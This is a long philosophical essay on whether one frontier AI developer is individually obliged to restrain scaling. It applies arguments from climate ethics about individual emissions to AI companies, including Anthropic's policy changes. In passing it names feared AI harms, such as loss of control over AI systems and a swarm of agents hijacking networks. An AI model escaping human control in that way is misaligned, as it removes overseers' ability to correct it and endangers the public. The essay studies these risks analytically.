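# Does a single AI developer have its own obligation to limit risky scaling, or only a collective one?

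## The question and the two meanings of obligation

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose the leaders of one of these companies think that its next model will add a small chance of catastrophe, but are fairly sure that rivals will train something similar within months whatever they decide. They can go ahead, delay the model, train a weaker one, or finish it and keep it off the market. Does the company have a moral reason of its own that is strong enough to require it to hold back? Or can we defend, at most, the claim that society has good reason to make all the companies hold back?

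Scaling means training more capable models with more computation, data and reinforcement learning (a method that scores a model's attempts and rewards the successful ones). Restraint means slowing, pausing or capping scaling, or withholding a finished model, because of its risks. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Restraint comes in degrees, so this delay counts, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in an essay that called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

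Earlier that autumn, Amodei (2026) had described the harms at issue in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, including loss of control over AI systems and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. His most concrete worry was about swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's fear, and nobody has measured the risk. But the moral question doesn't require a measurement, because it concerns what a developer should do given what it has reason to believe at the time.

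Anthropic has taken a position on this question in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to its models. The policy used to commit the company to reducing the risk from those models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic changed this in 2026, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that the total risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others went on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

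The revised policy separates the measures Anthropic plans for itself from those it recommends to the whole industry, a split that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes. Amodei's September plan is divided in a similar way. Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own, while limits on the pace of progress would need other companies and governments. Neither commits Anthropic to the view that it has an obligation, since a company can promise something it thinks it was free to refuse. Amodei (2026) came closer to that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". He did not make this conditional on what rivals would do.

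### Whether a company can have obligations at all

Talking about a company's beliefs and duties is partly shorthand. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) ask how responsibility for the direction of AI should fall on individuals, companies and governments. They think that, in a deeper sense, probably only individuals can bear responsibility, because a company is not conscious and forms no preferences of its own. For practical purposes, they assign it to companies anyway. Courts already treat companies as legal persons with legal responsibilities, and people readily say that a retailer ought to check that its suppliers respect human rights. They also note that if we assign responsibility where it will be most effective, big companies should probably carry more of it than most individuals.

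That pragmatic answer is enough here. An AI company has people and procedures for deciding whether to train a model, and those people can weigh moral reasons. A reader who thinks that only human beings have obligations can substitute the directors and executives for the company, and the same puzzle arises. An executive who refuses to approve a training run may expect the board to find somebody who will, just as a company that refuses may expect a rival to go ahead.

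Persson and Hedlund discuss what they call forward-looking responsibility, which is about what an agent ought to do from now on rather than who is to blame for something that has already happened. The question about scaling is also forward-looking, because it arises before the model exists. A developer that takes an unjustified risk is still at fault even if no catastrophe occurs.

### A dispute about driving for fun

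The distinction between a developer's own obligation and one that society may enforce comes from climate ethics. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) argued that no moral requirement forbids people to emit reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas solely for enjoyment. Their standard example is "joyguzzling", or driving a gas guzzler for fun. They reviewed several arguments for such a requirement, including that joyguzzling contributes to harm and that it exceeds a person's fair share of emissions, and concluded that none succeeds.

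In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’* (2018), they allow that leaving the car at home may well be "optimal or virtuous". They deny only that a person who takes the drive violates a requirement.

In *Don't Join the Joyride*, Skjerve and Lavik (2019) replied using the same narrow meaning of obligation. In their sense, a person who violates a moral requirement deserves blame, but does not necessarily earn praise by meeting it. This matters for AI because much of the argument about pauses is about whether pausing would be a good thing for a company to do. Even if it would be, whether a company that carries on does anything wrong is a separate question.

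Skjerve and Lavik first used counterexamples to argue that an act can be wrong even when it almost certainly makes no difference. They then argued that, even if Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong are right about the single drive, they have answered only one of the two questions that the word "obligation" covers. Both replies focus on harm and set aside the objections that joyguzzling shows poor character, sets a bad example or rests on a principle that not everyone could follow. Skjerve and Lavik reasoned that people want less driving because they want less global warming, and that a good argument should reflect this. They did not claim that the other objections were false. The same standard seems right for AI, where an argument for restraint should be connected to lowering the risk, since that is why people ask for restraint.

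Skjerve and Lavik write about motorists and do not discuss AI. No published work seems to have applied their distinction to AI developers, so applying it here goes beyond their paper and could fail where companies differ from drivers.

### The two definitions

In Skjerve and Lavik's terms, an individual has an *autonomous* moral obligation "if and only if he or she has a sufficient moral reason" to act in accordance with a norm. A norm obligates a person *heteronomously* "if the community the person belongs to has a sufficient moral reason" for sanctioning it by social control. To sanction a norm, in this sense, is to back it with approval and penalties. (The verb can also mean "to permit", which would turn the definition upside down.)

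A sufficient reason is one that outweighs the opposing considerations. Skjerve and Lavik hold that harm is always a reason for assigning a duty, but that benefits can outweigh it, and then there is no duty. So a developer whose model adds some risk may have *a* moral reason to hold back, as nearly everyone would concede, and still have no autonomous obligation.

The two definitions differ in their logic. Autonomous obligation is defined with "if and only if", so a developer without a sufficient reason of its own has no such obligation. Heteronomous obligation is defined only with "if", so good reason for enforcement is enough to create the obligation, but it might also arise in some other way when the community lacks such a reason. Skjerve and Lavik offer no other way, and they probably meant the condition to be complete. Anyone who claims that a developer has *no* heteronomous obligation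 has to read the definition that way.

Both concepts are normative. A heteronomous obligation depends on which norms a community should back, not on which it does back. In a country where nobody thinks worse of a company for training a dangerous model, the company may still have a heteronomous obligation to refrain, because people there may have good reason to start thinking worse of it. An angry campaign based on a mistake about the risk creates no heteronomous obligation, however much it hurts the company. Skjerve and Lavik obscure this slightly when they recommend the heteronomous concept as probably closer to what a layperson understands by a moral obligation. The layperson they describe would point to norms that a group already enforces or has internalized, while their own definition concerns norms that the group ought to enforce.

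They use "social control" to mean praise, condemnation and critique, along with the feelings these instil, such as guilt and pride. A company has no feelings, so social control of an AI developer has to work on the people who run, staff, fund or buy from it. When the agent is a large company, it is natural to count law as social control too, and the term includes law in the rest of this discussion. This wider sense is not in the original paper, where they say legal norms need moral norms in order to work. They argue that a country can hardly root out corruption by law while its citizens see nothing wrong with it.

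The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used these labels earlier and differently. In the chapter *Duty*, he called a duty autonomous when the agent's own concern for someone's good makes an action necessary, and heteronomous when another party commands the action under threat of punishment. For Skjerve and Lavik, a heteronomous obligation requires no actual command, only a community with good reason to apply pressure.

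### Two things that "collective" can mean

People who say that the obligation to limit scaling is "only collective" may mean either of two things. The first is that developers hold the obligation together. On this view, the frontier companies jointly ought to keep the pace of scaling safe, somewhat as the crew of a ship jointly ought to bring it into port, and no single company has an obligation to achieve this by itself. The second is that the wider community may enforce restraint on each company. On this view, the norm applies to each developer separately, and the reasons for it belong to everyone who has to live with the risk, including people who have never built a model. Only the second claim is about heteronomous obligation.

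Either can hold without the other. The developers might owe it to the rest of the world to agree on a limit among themselves even if no outside body could enforce one without doing more harm than good. Or they may be unable to act as a group even though a legislature can bind each of them. This second case is plausible, given that Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help slow the frontier are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

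The dispute about driving rarely considers the obligations of groups, because joyriders are numerous, mostly never meet, and do not coordinate. Frontier developers are few, and their chief executives answer one another in public, so the idea that they hold an obligation together deserves more attention than it would for motorists. The word "responsibility" does not help to distinguish a collective obligation from an individual one. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) identifies three things that philosophers commonly mean by the word: being the author of an act and liable for it, being in charge of a task, and owing others a justification. "The industry is responsible" could mean any of them. An obligation to limit scaling is closest to being in charge of a task, but this leaves open whether the industry holds that task as a body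 or each company holds a part of it.

### Four combinations

The definitions refer to different parties' reasons, so a developer can have both kinds of obligation, either one alone, or neither. The cases in the table are invented.

| | The community has sufficient reason to enforce restraint | The community lacks sufficient reason to enforce restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer has sufficient reason of its own to hold back** | A developer's next model would add a serious risk that no rival is about to create. A legal limit would prevent it at modest cost. | A developer finds a danger in its own model that outsiders have no means of checking. It ought to withhold the model, but any rule that outsiders could enforce would block many harmless models as well. |
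| **The developer lacks sufficient reason of its own to hold back** | A developer's pause would change nothing, because a rival would release an equivalent model the same month. A limit on all developers would greatly lower the risk. | A developer's next model adds a negligible risk and promises large medical benefits. A rule against such models would lose the benefits and prevent almost no harm. |

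Most of the disagreement concerns the lower left cell. A company that says restraint would be pointless alone, and asks for regulation of everyone, is in effect placing itself there. If it is right about the facts, and if only the difference its own act makes can count morally, it has no autonomous obligation to hold back, but others may be justified in condemning it for not doing so. Skjerve and Lavik accept this consequence, saying that negative sanctions may be appropriate even when the individual has no moral reason to refrain from the act. Whether it is fair to blame an agent for doing what it had no sufficient reason to avoid is a hard question, and the answer determines how far the heteronomous concept should count as a kind of obligation.

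A developer can move from one cell to another. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, as quoted by Skjerve and Lavik, allow that a near-universal social norm against joyguzzling might itself create a moral requirement to refrain. By the same reasoning, a company with no autonomous obligation to limit scaling today could acquire one once a norm or law takes hold, for instance because its rivals would then be holding back too.

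### Three ways in which an act can relate to a harm

The claim "my contribution makes no real difference" can be true for several reasons. Skjerve and Lavik think the reason matters morally, and they distinguish three kinds of case.

In a *drop-in-the-ocean case*, each act does a tiny but real harm, and the harms add up. Skjerve and Lavik use a pinch to illustrate how little harm it takes to create an obligation. Someone who pinches your finger for no particular reason, causing about one second of moderate pain, has done something they were obligated not to do. Skjerve and Lavik conclude that if joyguzzling does even a little harm of this kind, people are required to refrain, because the pleasure of the drive is inessential and easy to replace.

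This does not carry over to AI as it stands, because AI may have large benefits. Philosophers chose joyguzzling as an example because it has so few. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Even if we doubt this forecast, we have to weigh a frontier model's benefits rather than dismiss them as we might for a Sunday drive. The harms also differ, since the pinch is certain and tiny, whereas a developer's next model brings a small chance of something enormous. To compare the two, we have to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the expected harm, and assume that expected harm counts morally in much the same way as actual harm.

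In an *overkill case*, the harm will occur whatever the agent does. Suppose Chuck, who is severely allergic to nuts, has a reaction on a plane. While a doctor tries to save him, another passenger, Bob, keeps eating peanuts, justifiably convinced that the damage is already done. Most people will probably feel that Bob still behaves reprehensibly. Skjerve and Lavik leave open whether he violates an obligation, because they deny that driving is an overkill case. It would be one only if the climate had already passed a point of no return or if politics could not possibly deliver the necessary emissions cuts, and they think nobody knows that either is true.

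A developer that says "our rivals will build it anyway" is describing its position as overkill. That description fits only if the developer has strong grounds for thinking its rivals will go ahead, and if a rival's model would cause the *same* harm, so that the developer's own model adds nothing. Bob's peanuts are redundant because Chuck can have the reaction only once. But two separately trained models may create two separate chances of disaster, in which case the first developer still adds risk even if a rival goes ahead.

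Skjerve and Lavik call the remaining kind an *emergence case*, in which no act does any harm by itself but a set of acts does. Sometimes the harm comes from how the acts combine. For example, one person lights a petrol stove in a tent where someone is asleep, another seals the vents, and the sleeper dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. In a *threshold case*, only the number of acts matters. Parents who don't vaccinate their child against measles harm no one else as long as nearly everyone around them vaccinates. But if enough families don't vaccinate, the community loses herd immunity, and people who cannot have the vaccine may suffer serious harm. Any one family's choice is very unlikely to be the one that ends herd immunity.

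Threshold cases and overkill differ in what the agent knows. Bob has strong reason to believe that the harm is inevitable, and the parents do not. A developer that is unsure whether the industry as a whole is past the point of safety is in the parents' position, so it cannot use Bob's excuse, if it is one. Skjerve and Lavik also point out that real cases are messier than the vaccination example. There may be many thresholds, and further acts can still do harm after one has been crossed. For example, after pollution has killed a coral reef, more pollution can still damage the rest of the ocean.

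Scaling may be a threshold case, in which one company's faster schedule might be harmless alone while the combined pace of all the companies leaves safety research too far behind. But an AI developer differs from the small contributors in these examples, such as a driver whose car could not flood Copenhagen by itself. If Amodei's fear about a swarm of agents is even roughly right, one company's system could do all the damage without any contribution from the others.

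## The case that a single developer has no personal obligation to hold back

The debate about driving for fun goes back to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He examined the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and concluded that none is defensible. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong later defended this view against critics. A developer could use much of their reasoning to deny that it has any obligation of its own. But philosophers have argued most about whether tiny additions to emissions do any harm, and for AI that question matters less than the simpler argument that somebody else would do the same thing.

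### Why the Sunday driver does nothing wrong

Sinnott-Armstrong's main point is that climate change will happen whether or not he takes the car out on Sunday, and that his drive would not cause it if nobody else emitted anything. E-International Relations' *Let's Be Rational* describes the drive as neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, much like a quart of water poured into a river that is going to flood anyway. In *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, Vance says that burning a gallon of fuel adds to the atmosphere's carbon dioxide in the same proportion as one drop from an eye-dropper adds to a flood a metre deep and over 40 times the area of Vatican City. If a drop is a twentieth of a millilitre, that is about one part in 350 trillion.

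The argument rests on the *difference principle*, on which an act's moral standing depends only on the difference it makes to harm and benefit. (This is unrelated to John Rawls's principle of the same name, which is about economic inequality.) Sinnott-Armstrong allows exceptions. Suppose more than enough people are already pushing a car off a cliff with an innocent person trapped inside, and you join in. You act wrongly even though you change nothing. According to *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, a lecturer's outline of the 2005 paper, he even counts you as a cause of the death, because you intend it and because what you are doing is unusual. The Sunday driver, by contrast, intends no harm and does what millions of other people do.

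Besides the arguments from harm and fair shares, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong reject the objections that joyguzzling shows a vice, has negative expected value and undermines political duties. Sinnott-Armstrong had already asked why driving for fun should be a vice if it harms nobody. The driver can answer the fair-shares objection with an argument from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, which Budolfson quotes in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*. Feinberg argues that where many small contributions build up into a harm, no single contribution is wrongful unless it breaks an official scheme that allocates shares. On this view, the driver has no share to exceed until a government sets up such a scheme.

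Individuals still have political duties on this view. Sinnott-Armstrong holds that governments must act on climate change and that individuals must press them to. If a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to repair it. A citizen has no obligation to fill one crack, even if the bridge would be sound once everybody had filled one, but does have an obligation to urge the government to make the repair. Nor does a citizen have to send the treasury a fuel tax that the government ought to levy but doesn't. He thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while campaigning to make Sunday driving illegal.

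On this view, an AI company can campaign for a legal limit on scaling and, without hypocrisy, keep scaling past that limit until it becomes law. The view also implies that a company acts wrongly if it tells the public only governments can solve the problem while lobbying against every serious attempt. The lecturer worries that Sinnott-Armstrong's reasoning would also excuse political inaction, since one person's letter to a politician probably changes nothing either. This is a real difficulty for ordinary voters, but much less of one for a frontier developer, which has lobbyists and technical knowledge that legislators need.

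Sinnott-Armstrong uses the example of a noisy airport to reject the principle that it is wrong to join a group whose actions together cause harm. Everyone is talking, so nobody can hear the announcements and some passengers miss their flights. You say fairly loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." He thinks you do nothing immoral, because the others will go on talking and the harm will occur anyway. Vance replies with a case in which one passenger is carrying a kidney for transplant, and the patient will die if she misses the announcement. Staff have handed out leaflets warning that the noise will probably do harm, and you have read yours. Your remark then seems wrong, even though it has no more effect than before. Some of the original example's appeal must therefore come from a missed flight not being very bad. The stakes with AI are far higher than a missed flight, but the harm is much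 less certain than in the kidney case, so neither example settles what a developer may do.

### Budolfson's asteroid

Budolfson thinks Sinnott-Armstrong weakened his own case by denying that individual emissions play any causal role in harming people. He prefers an argument from futility, which does not depend on that denial.

He starts with an asteroid that will kill everyone whatever anybody does, so nobody has to do anything about it. In the next version, humanity can destroy the asteroid only if everyone gathers in Kansas and fires ray guns at it in unison. You have to go if you have good reason to expect everyone else to go, but you may spend your last days at home if you know that far too few will turn up. So a group can be required to avert a disaster while a member who knows that the group will fail is not required to take part.

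The last version of the story is closer to climate change. A human mining expedition knocked the asteroid toward Earth, so humans caused the threat. Each person who fires from Kansas delays the end of the world by a thousandth of a second. Budolfson thinks it is still permissible to stay at home, because you would be giving up a week of your remaining life to give everybody else a delay too short to notice.

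Budolfson turns this into what he calls the Non-Cooperation Principle. It applies when you know that most others will not cooperate and that the result will be bad for everyone. You then have no duty to cooperate if you also know four things:

- cooperating would cost you a significant sacrifice;
- no significant reason favours it, whether the reason concerns people's welfare or their rights;
- most of the others would not cooperate even in your exact situation;
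- cooperating would not make you part of a successful solution to some other collective problem.

Whether the principle applies depends mostly on the condition about reasons. Anyone who thinks that a developer's next model adds a real risk will say that the company has a significant reason to hold back, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Budolfson argues separately that ordinary emissions meet the condition. He imagines a power plant whose water vapour causes about one snowstorm a year in a neighbouring country, where your own use of electricity adds only a few extra flurries. The analogy may fit running a fridge, but a company would have to show that it also fits training a frontier model.

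Budolfson thinks nobody has to be a "sucker" who cooperates while almost everyone else defects, but that refusing once most others cooperate is free-riding and often wrong. A developer that relies on this argument today would lose its excuse if its rivals began to hold back.

### Three ways to make the argument for a developer

In AI, a company's *marginal contribution* is the total risk with its project minus the total risk without it, after other developers have responded to its exit. A developer can argue that its contribution is zero or even negative.

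The most modest claim is that a single developer's exit changes nothing because several other companies already train similar models. If the danger lies in the existence of models with a certain capability, removing one company's model leaves the world exposed to the others. This argument holds only if the harm is the same whether or not the developer exits.

A developer can grant that its project adds some risk and still argue that rivals would replace it. If the company shut down, its researchers, customers, investors and chips would move to other companies in the industry, which would grow until the total risk was back where it started. This *replacement argument* is stronger than the modest claim because even a developer with half the market could use it. But the replacement has to be complete and fairly quick. If rivals replace only nine tenths of the lost work, a tenth of the risk the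 company added is gone for good, which could be a lot if the risk is catastrophic.

The boldest claim is that exit would make things worse, because the company is more careful than those that would take its place. Anthropic came close to this claim when it changed its policy in 2026 and warned that the least careful developers would set the pace. If staying in business lowers the chance of a catastrophe, the company's marginal contribution to the risk is negative, and the difference principle gives it a moral reason to keep building. The principle gives Sinnott-Armstrong's driver no such reason to drive. If the company lowers the chance by enough, that reason may outweigh all the reasons against building, and the company would then have its own obligation to continue, even though the argument was meant to show only that it was free to choose.

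That duty would cover only the scaling a company needs to keep its influence, and it would last only as long as the company really was more careful than its rivals. The least careful developer cannot honestly make this argument unless some newcomer would be even worse. A company also cannot claim both that its choices make no difference and that its presence makes the world noticeably safer. If its presence does make the world safer, it has to count the harm it does along with the good, including any pressure it puts on rivals to go faster.

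Being safer than a rival doesn't by itself justify building a model, because a safer developer can still add to the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's project carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 4%. If only one of them will ever build the model, the careful one should do it. But if the rival will build in either case and the two risks are independent, the total is about 5.9% with both projects and 4% with the rival alone, so the careful developer adds nearly two percentage points by taking part. To avoid raising the total, it would have to cut the rival's risk roughly in half, for example through better safety research or by setting a standard that the rival then has to meet.

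The argument has a further limit, because Budolfson himself does not think futility excuses everything. Stealing someone's property is wrong even if another thief would have taken it anyway, because it violates the owner's rights. So the replacement argument fails if imposing a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it violates their rights in the same way.

### Can a small addition do harm?

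Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong deny that a single car trip causes even a tiny part of the harm from climate change. They think the harm is emergent, meaning that it belongs to a large collection and not to its parts. A puddle of oil is very slimy even though no molecule in it is slightly slimy. In the same way, they argue, individual molecules of greenhouse gas do not cause small parts of floods and droughts, because only larger groups of molecules make the climate more dangerous.

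The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell found this "deeply bizarre" in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020). If a collection of *n* molecules does harm, either there is a smallest number, *m*, at which the harm occurs, or there isn't. If there is, the molecule that brings the collection from *m* − 1 to *m* makes the difference. If there isn't, because the harm is a matter of chance, then larger collections must make it more likely, so at least some additions raise the risk. Since we can't tell where we are in the sequence, Chappell concludes that the expected harm of one more molecule is 1/*n* of the expected harm of all *n*.

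This also applies to emergent properties. Ice's crystalline structure is emergent and takes at least 275 water molecules to form, so the 275th can make the difference. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong also said that a molecule of oil could hardly reduce an engine's chance of failure by 1/10²⁵. Chappell answers that if the first molecules do less than their proportionate share, some later ones must do more, because together they must account for the whole effect.

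The reply is that some boundaries are vague. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that plucking one hair never makes a person bald, although plucking all of them does. Vance uses a case adapted from Derek Parfit, in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial once. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. Vance quotes Julia Nefsky, who argues that such cases have no tipping point because the boundary between one morally relevant outcome and the next is vague.

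Chappell seems right about most of the harms that matter here. "Bald" is vague, but whether an engine fails or a flood drowns someone is a physical fact. The disasters people fear most from AI are also definite events, such as the release of a pathogen or the hijacking of a computer network. Vagueness may matter more if people lose control of AI gradually, with no clear date when it happened. Even then, a developer that relied on vague boundaries would be betting that its model could not also cause a more definite disaster.

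Chappell's exact figure of 1/*n* is less secure than the argument that some increment must matter, because the figure depends on knowing nothing about where the threshold lies. A developer that tests its models knows something about this, so the expected harm of its next step could be well below or far above the average.

Defenders of the driver have a better reply, which is about timing and does not depend on emergence. Suppose your drive is the one that pushes the climate past a tipping point. In a passage that Vance quotes, Budolfson argues that if you had stayed at home, someone else's emissions would have done it at essentially the same time. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong put the difference at a fraction of a second. Defenders can therefore accept everything Chappell says about increments and still hold that the drive is harmless for practical purposes. But they have to assume that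 the world will keep emitting past the threshold. If governments eventually stop emissions just short of a threshold, the total matters, and an extra contribution could push the world past it.

### Billions of drivers and a handful of companies

A driver's restraint delays the tipping point by a fraction of a second, while a frontier developer's might delay a dangerous model by months, or not at all. A delay of months could matter a great deal if the worry is that safety research is behind. So although the reply about timing is nearly decisive for the driver, its strength for a developer depends on how far ahead the company is and how fast the others would catch up.

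The climate philosophers did not mean their conclusion to cover contributors as large as a frontier developer. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong defend only "reasonable amounts" of emissions. Budolfson defends what reasonable people emit in their daily lives, but not pollution that tangibly harms others or that people could avoid without much sacrifice. A frontier developer is more like a large oil company, or even a country. The outline attributes to Sinnott-Armstrong the view that the United States has a special obligation to help mitigate climate change, even though other countries would keep emitting. He evidently doesn't think that every contributor to a shared problem is excused because its restraint would be futile. This doesn't prove that a developer is bound in the same way, since governments have duties that companies lack.

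His test for what counts as a cause also fits developers badly. He excuses the driver partly because driving is so common, but only a few companies train frontier models. If unusualness is a reason to call an act a cause, it counts against them.

A developer is also less able to predict what others will do. Someone who predicts that billions of people will keep driving next week is almost certainly right. A developer that predicts what four or five boards of directors will do after it stops is guessing about a few people, who may be waiting to see what it does. Budolfson's permission applies to those who *know* that the others will not cooperate, and a company may only suspect it.

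The argument that a single driver contributes very little is therefore of little use to an AI company. The replacement argument doesn't depend on the size of the contribution, and it could be sound for a company of any size if its claims about the company's rivals are true.

Even then it would refute only an autonomous obligation. Vance quotes Sinnott-Armstrong as saying of the airport example that "maybe there should be a rule (or law)" against talking so loudly. According to the lecturer, Sinnott-Armstrong also allows that we might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving, and that people who make a habit of it should perhaps feel guilty and ashamed. The lecturer asks how it can be that people should feel guilty if they haven't failed in an obligation. One answer, using Skjerve and Lavik's heteronomous concept, is that the community may still have good reason to instil the guilt.

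The replacement argument has even less force against a rule for everyone. If a rule stops every developer, none can take another's place. If a company says its own restraint would be useless because its rivals would carry on, that gives the community a reason to restrain all of them.

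## The case that a small added risk is enough to oblige

One can accept the difference principle and still reject the driver's defence, because the principle does not specify how likely a difference must be before it counts. If a small chance of vast harm counts as a large difference, a developer whose next model adds such a chance has a reason of its own to hold back, even if the model will probably hurt nobody.

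### Small chances and large stakes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that we may not ignore a small chance when the stakes are very high, or when people will take the same chance very many times. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million or less. Each reactor component might then have a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many components in many reactors, the engineers would soon have run that risk a million times, making the chance of at least one catastrophe about 63%.

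A 1-in-*n* chance of causing a harm *n* times as large has the same expected harm as causing the smaller harm for certain. This applies to threshold cases, where most contributions make no difference but one triggers the harm. Suppose a thousand factories each empty one tank into a lake, and one of the tanks, nobody knows which, will make the water lethal and kill a thousand people. Each tank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people, so its expected harm is one death.

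Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, applies this reasoning to emissions. If harm rises in steps, most people's emissions hurt nobody and a few people's set off an extra storm or epidemic. Nobody knows whose will, so he calculates his expected harm by multiplying the total harm from global emissions during his lifetime by his share of them. He starts from an estimate of 300,000 climate deaths in 2010, raises it to 540,000 a year for a warmer world, and assumes that rate lasts a thousand years, for a total of 540 million deaths. An average person in a high-emitting country contributes about one two-billionth of the emissions, so their expected harm is about a quarter of a death plus about 290 cases of serious hardship. Cullity thinks the true figure is probably higher.

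Cullity also answers the driver's reply about timing, and the answer holds even if the world never stops warming. If a higher average temperature this century means more total harm in the next, then some tiny increases in that average must add to the harm, and one person's emissions may cause one of those increases.

### Broome's argument and a reply

In *Against Denialism*, John Broome (2019) argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. His argument relies on the instability of the atmosphere. *Against Broome's “Against Denialism”* (Bakshi 2023) quotes him as writing that a single Sunday drive will completely change the world's weather within a few decades, so that typhoons form at other times and places and different people catch cholera. The drive is about as likely to do good as harm, but more greenhouse gas makes the climate worse on average, so the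 drive's expected effect is harmful. Economists estimate that expected harm with the *social cost of carbon*, the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

In *The focus on emissions*, part of a 2023 essay for an online textbook of utilitarianism, Broome cites an estimate that emissions do $185 of harm a tonne. He adds his own rough calculation that a tonne shortens people's lives by about four hours in total. A typical European emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime, and so shortens other people's lives by about three months in total. For an average American, Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, puts the loss at about half a year if the world responds fairly strongly to climate change, and six or seven years if it responds very weakly. So one person's emissions do much more harm when everybody else does little about the problem, which counts against treating other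 people's inaction as an excuse.

Bakshi objects that Broome's reasoning would make breathing wrong. If any expected harm makes an act wrong, we ought to skip a breath whenever we comfortably can. The usual answer is that breathing only returns carbon that plants recently took out of the air. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this answer because only expected harm matters on Broome's view. That seems mistaken, since an act that adds no carbon overall gives us no reason to expect a worse climate. Bakshi also argues that staying at home disturbs the weather too, so Broome must condemn both driving and not driving. But staying at home only changes which storms occur, while the expected harm of driving comes from making storms more common.

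Bakshi's objection to the social cost of carbon is better. One economic model compares two futures that differ by a billion tonnes of carbon and divides the difference in damage by a billion. Someone who thinks a single drive is harmless can agree that a billion tonnes does harm and still reject the division. He is right that the division needs an argument. The threshold argument supplies part of one, because the harm has to begin somewhere between the first tonne and the billionth. But it supports only a claim about the average tonne, and a particular tonne might do much less harm.

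This objection does little to help a developer, because we can assess directly whether its model might escape control or help somebody make a weapon. We don't have to estimate that risk by dividing up the risk from the whole industry.

### Systems with slack

The standard objection to threshold arguments is that real systems have buffers, so your chance of making a difference in a particular case may be well below the average. A supermarket throws away some unsold chicken every week, and its manager changes the order only when sales move well outside their normal range. If you stop buying chicken, you will almost certainly add to the waste and change nothing else. Suppose the order changes in steps of a thousand chickens. According to the threshold argument, you have a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a change, but your real chance may be one in a million. For AI, the buffers might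 be security teams, human checks and defences that let society absorb a slightly more capable model without disaster.

Chappell's answer about molecules applies here too. If some steps are safer than average, others must be more dangerous. Suppose that a thousand equal increases in AI capability are certain to cause a disaster at some point, so the average risk is 0.1% per step. If buffers make each of the first 900 steps a hundred times safer than that, those steps together carry less than 1% of the risk. The last hundred must then carry more than 99%, or about 1% each, which is ten times the average. Even a step that a developer knows is one of the safe ones may matter. If the disaster would kill ten million people, that step still adds a hundred expected deaths.

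So the objection helps those who have good evidence that they are far from the threshold. A shopper may well have such evidence, since the supermarket's sales vary little from week to week. A frontier developer has less, because each new model is meant to do things earlier ones couldn't, so the safe record of the earlier models is only partial evidence about the next.

### The taxi and the rising bridge

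In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with our two closest family members as a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced in August 2025 about whether to release a new model, GPT-5.

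Häggström points out three differences between the two cases. Nobody has a reliable probability of harm from the model, the stakes are larger, and the driver at least asked his passengers for permission. He thinks all three make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. This is less clear for the stakes, because a useful model may do vastly more good than saving five minutes. Larger stakes strengthen the obligation only if the possible harm grows by more than the possible benefit.

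Humanity's survival after the release of GPT-5 doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. Häggström gives a precedent from 1945, when physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead, although the report on the question called further work "highly desirable". The people who approved the test didn't know, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

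Häggström would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization, since he thinks crossing a street carries a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe. At one in a million the sum looks very different:

10⁻⁶ × 8,000,000,000 people = 8,000 expected deaths.

He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight, but he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous outcome is close to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether to trust such calculations, and Bakshi notes that some think it irrational to count minuscule chances at all. Including future generations makes the problem worse. If 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. On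 some larger estimates of the future population, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ means an expected loss of trillions, and anyone who acted on that would have to avoid even ordinary activities such as crossing the street.

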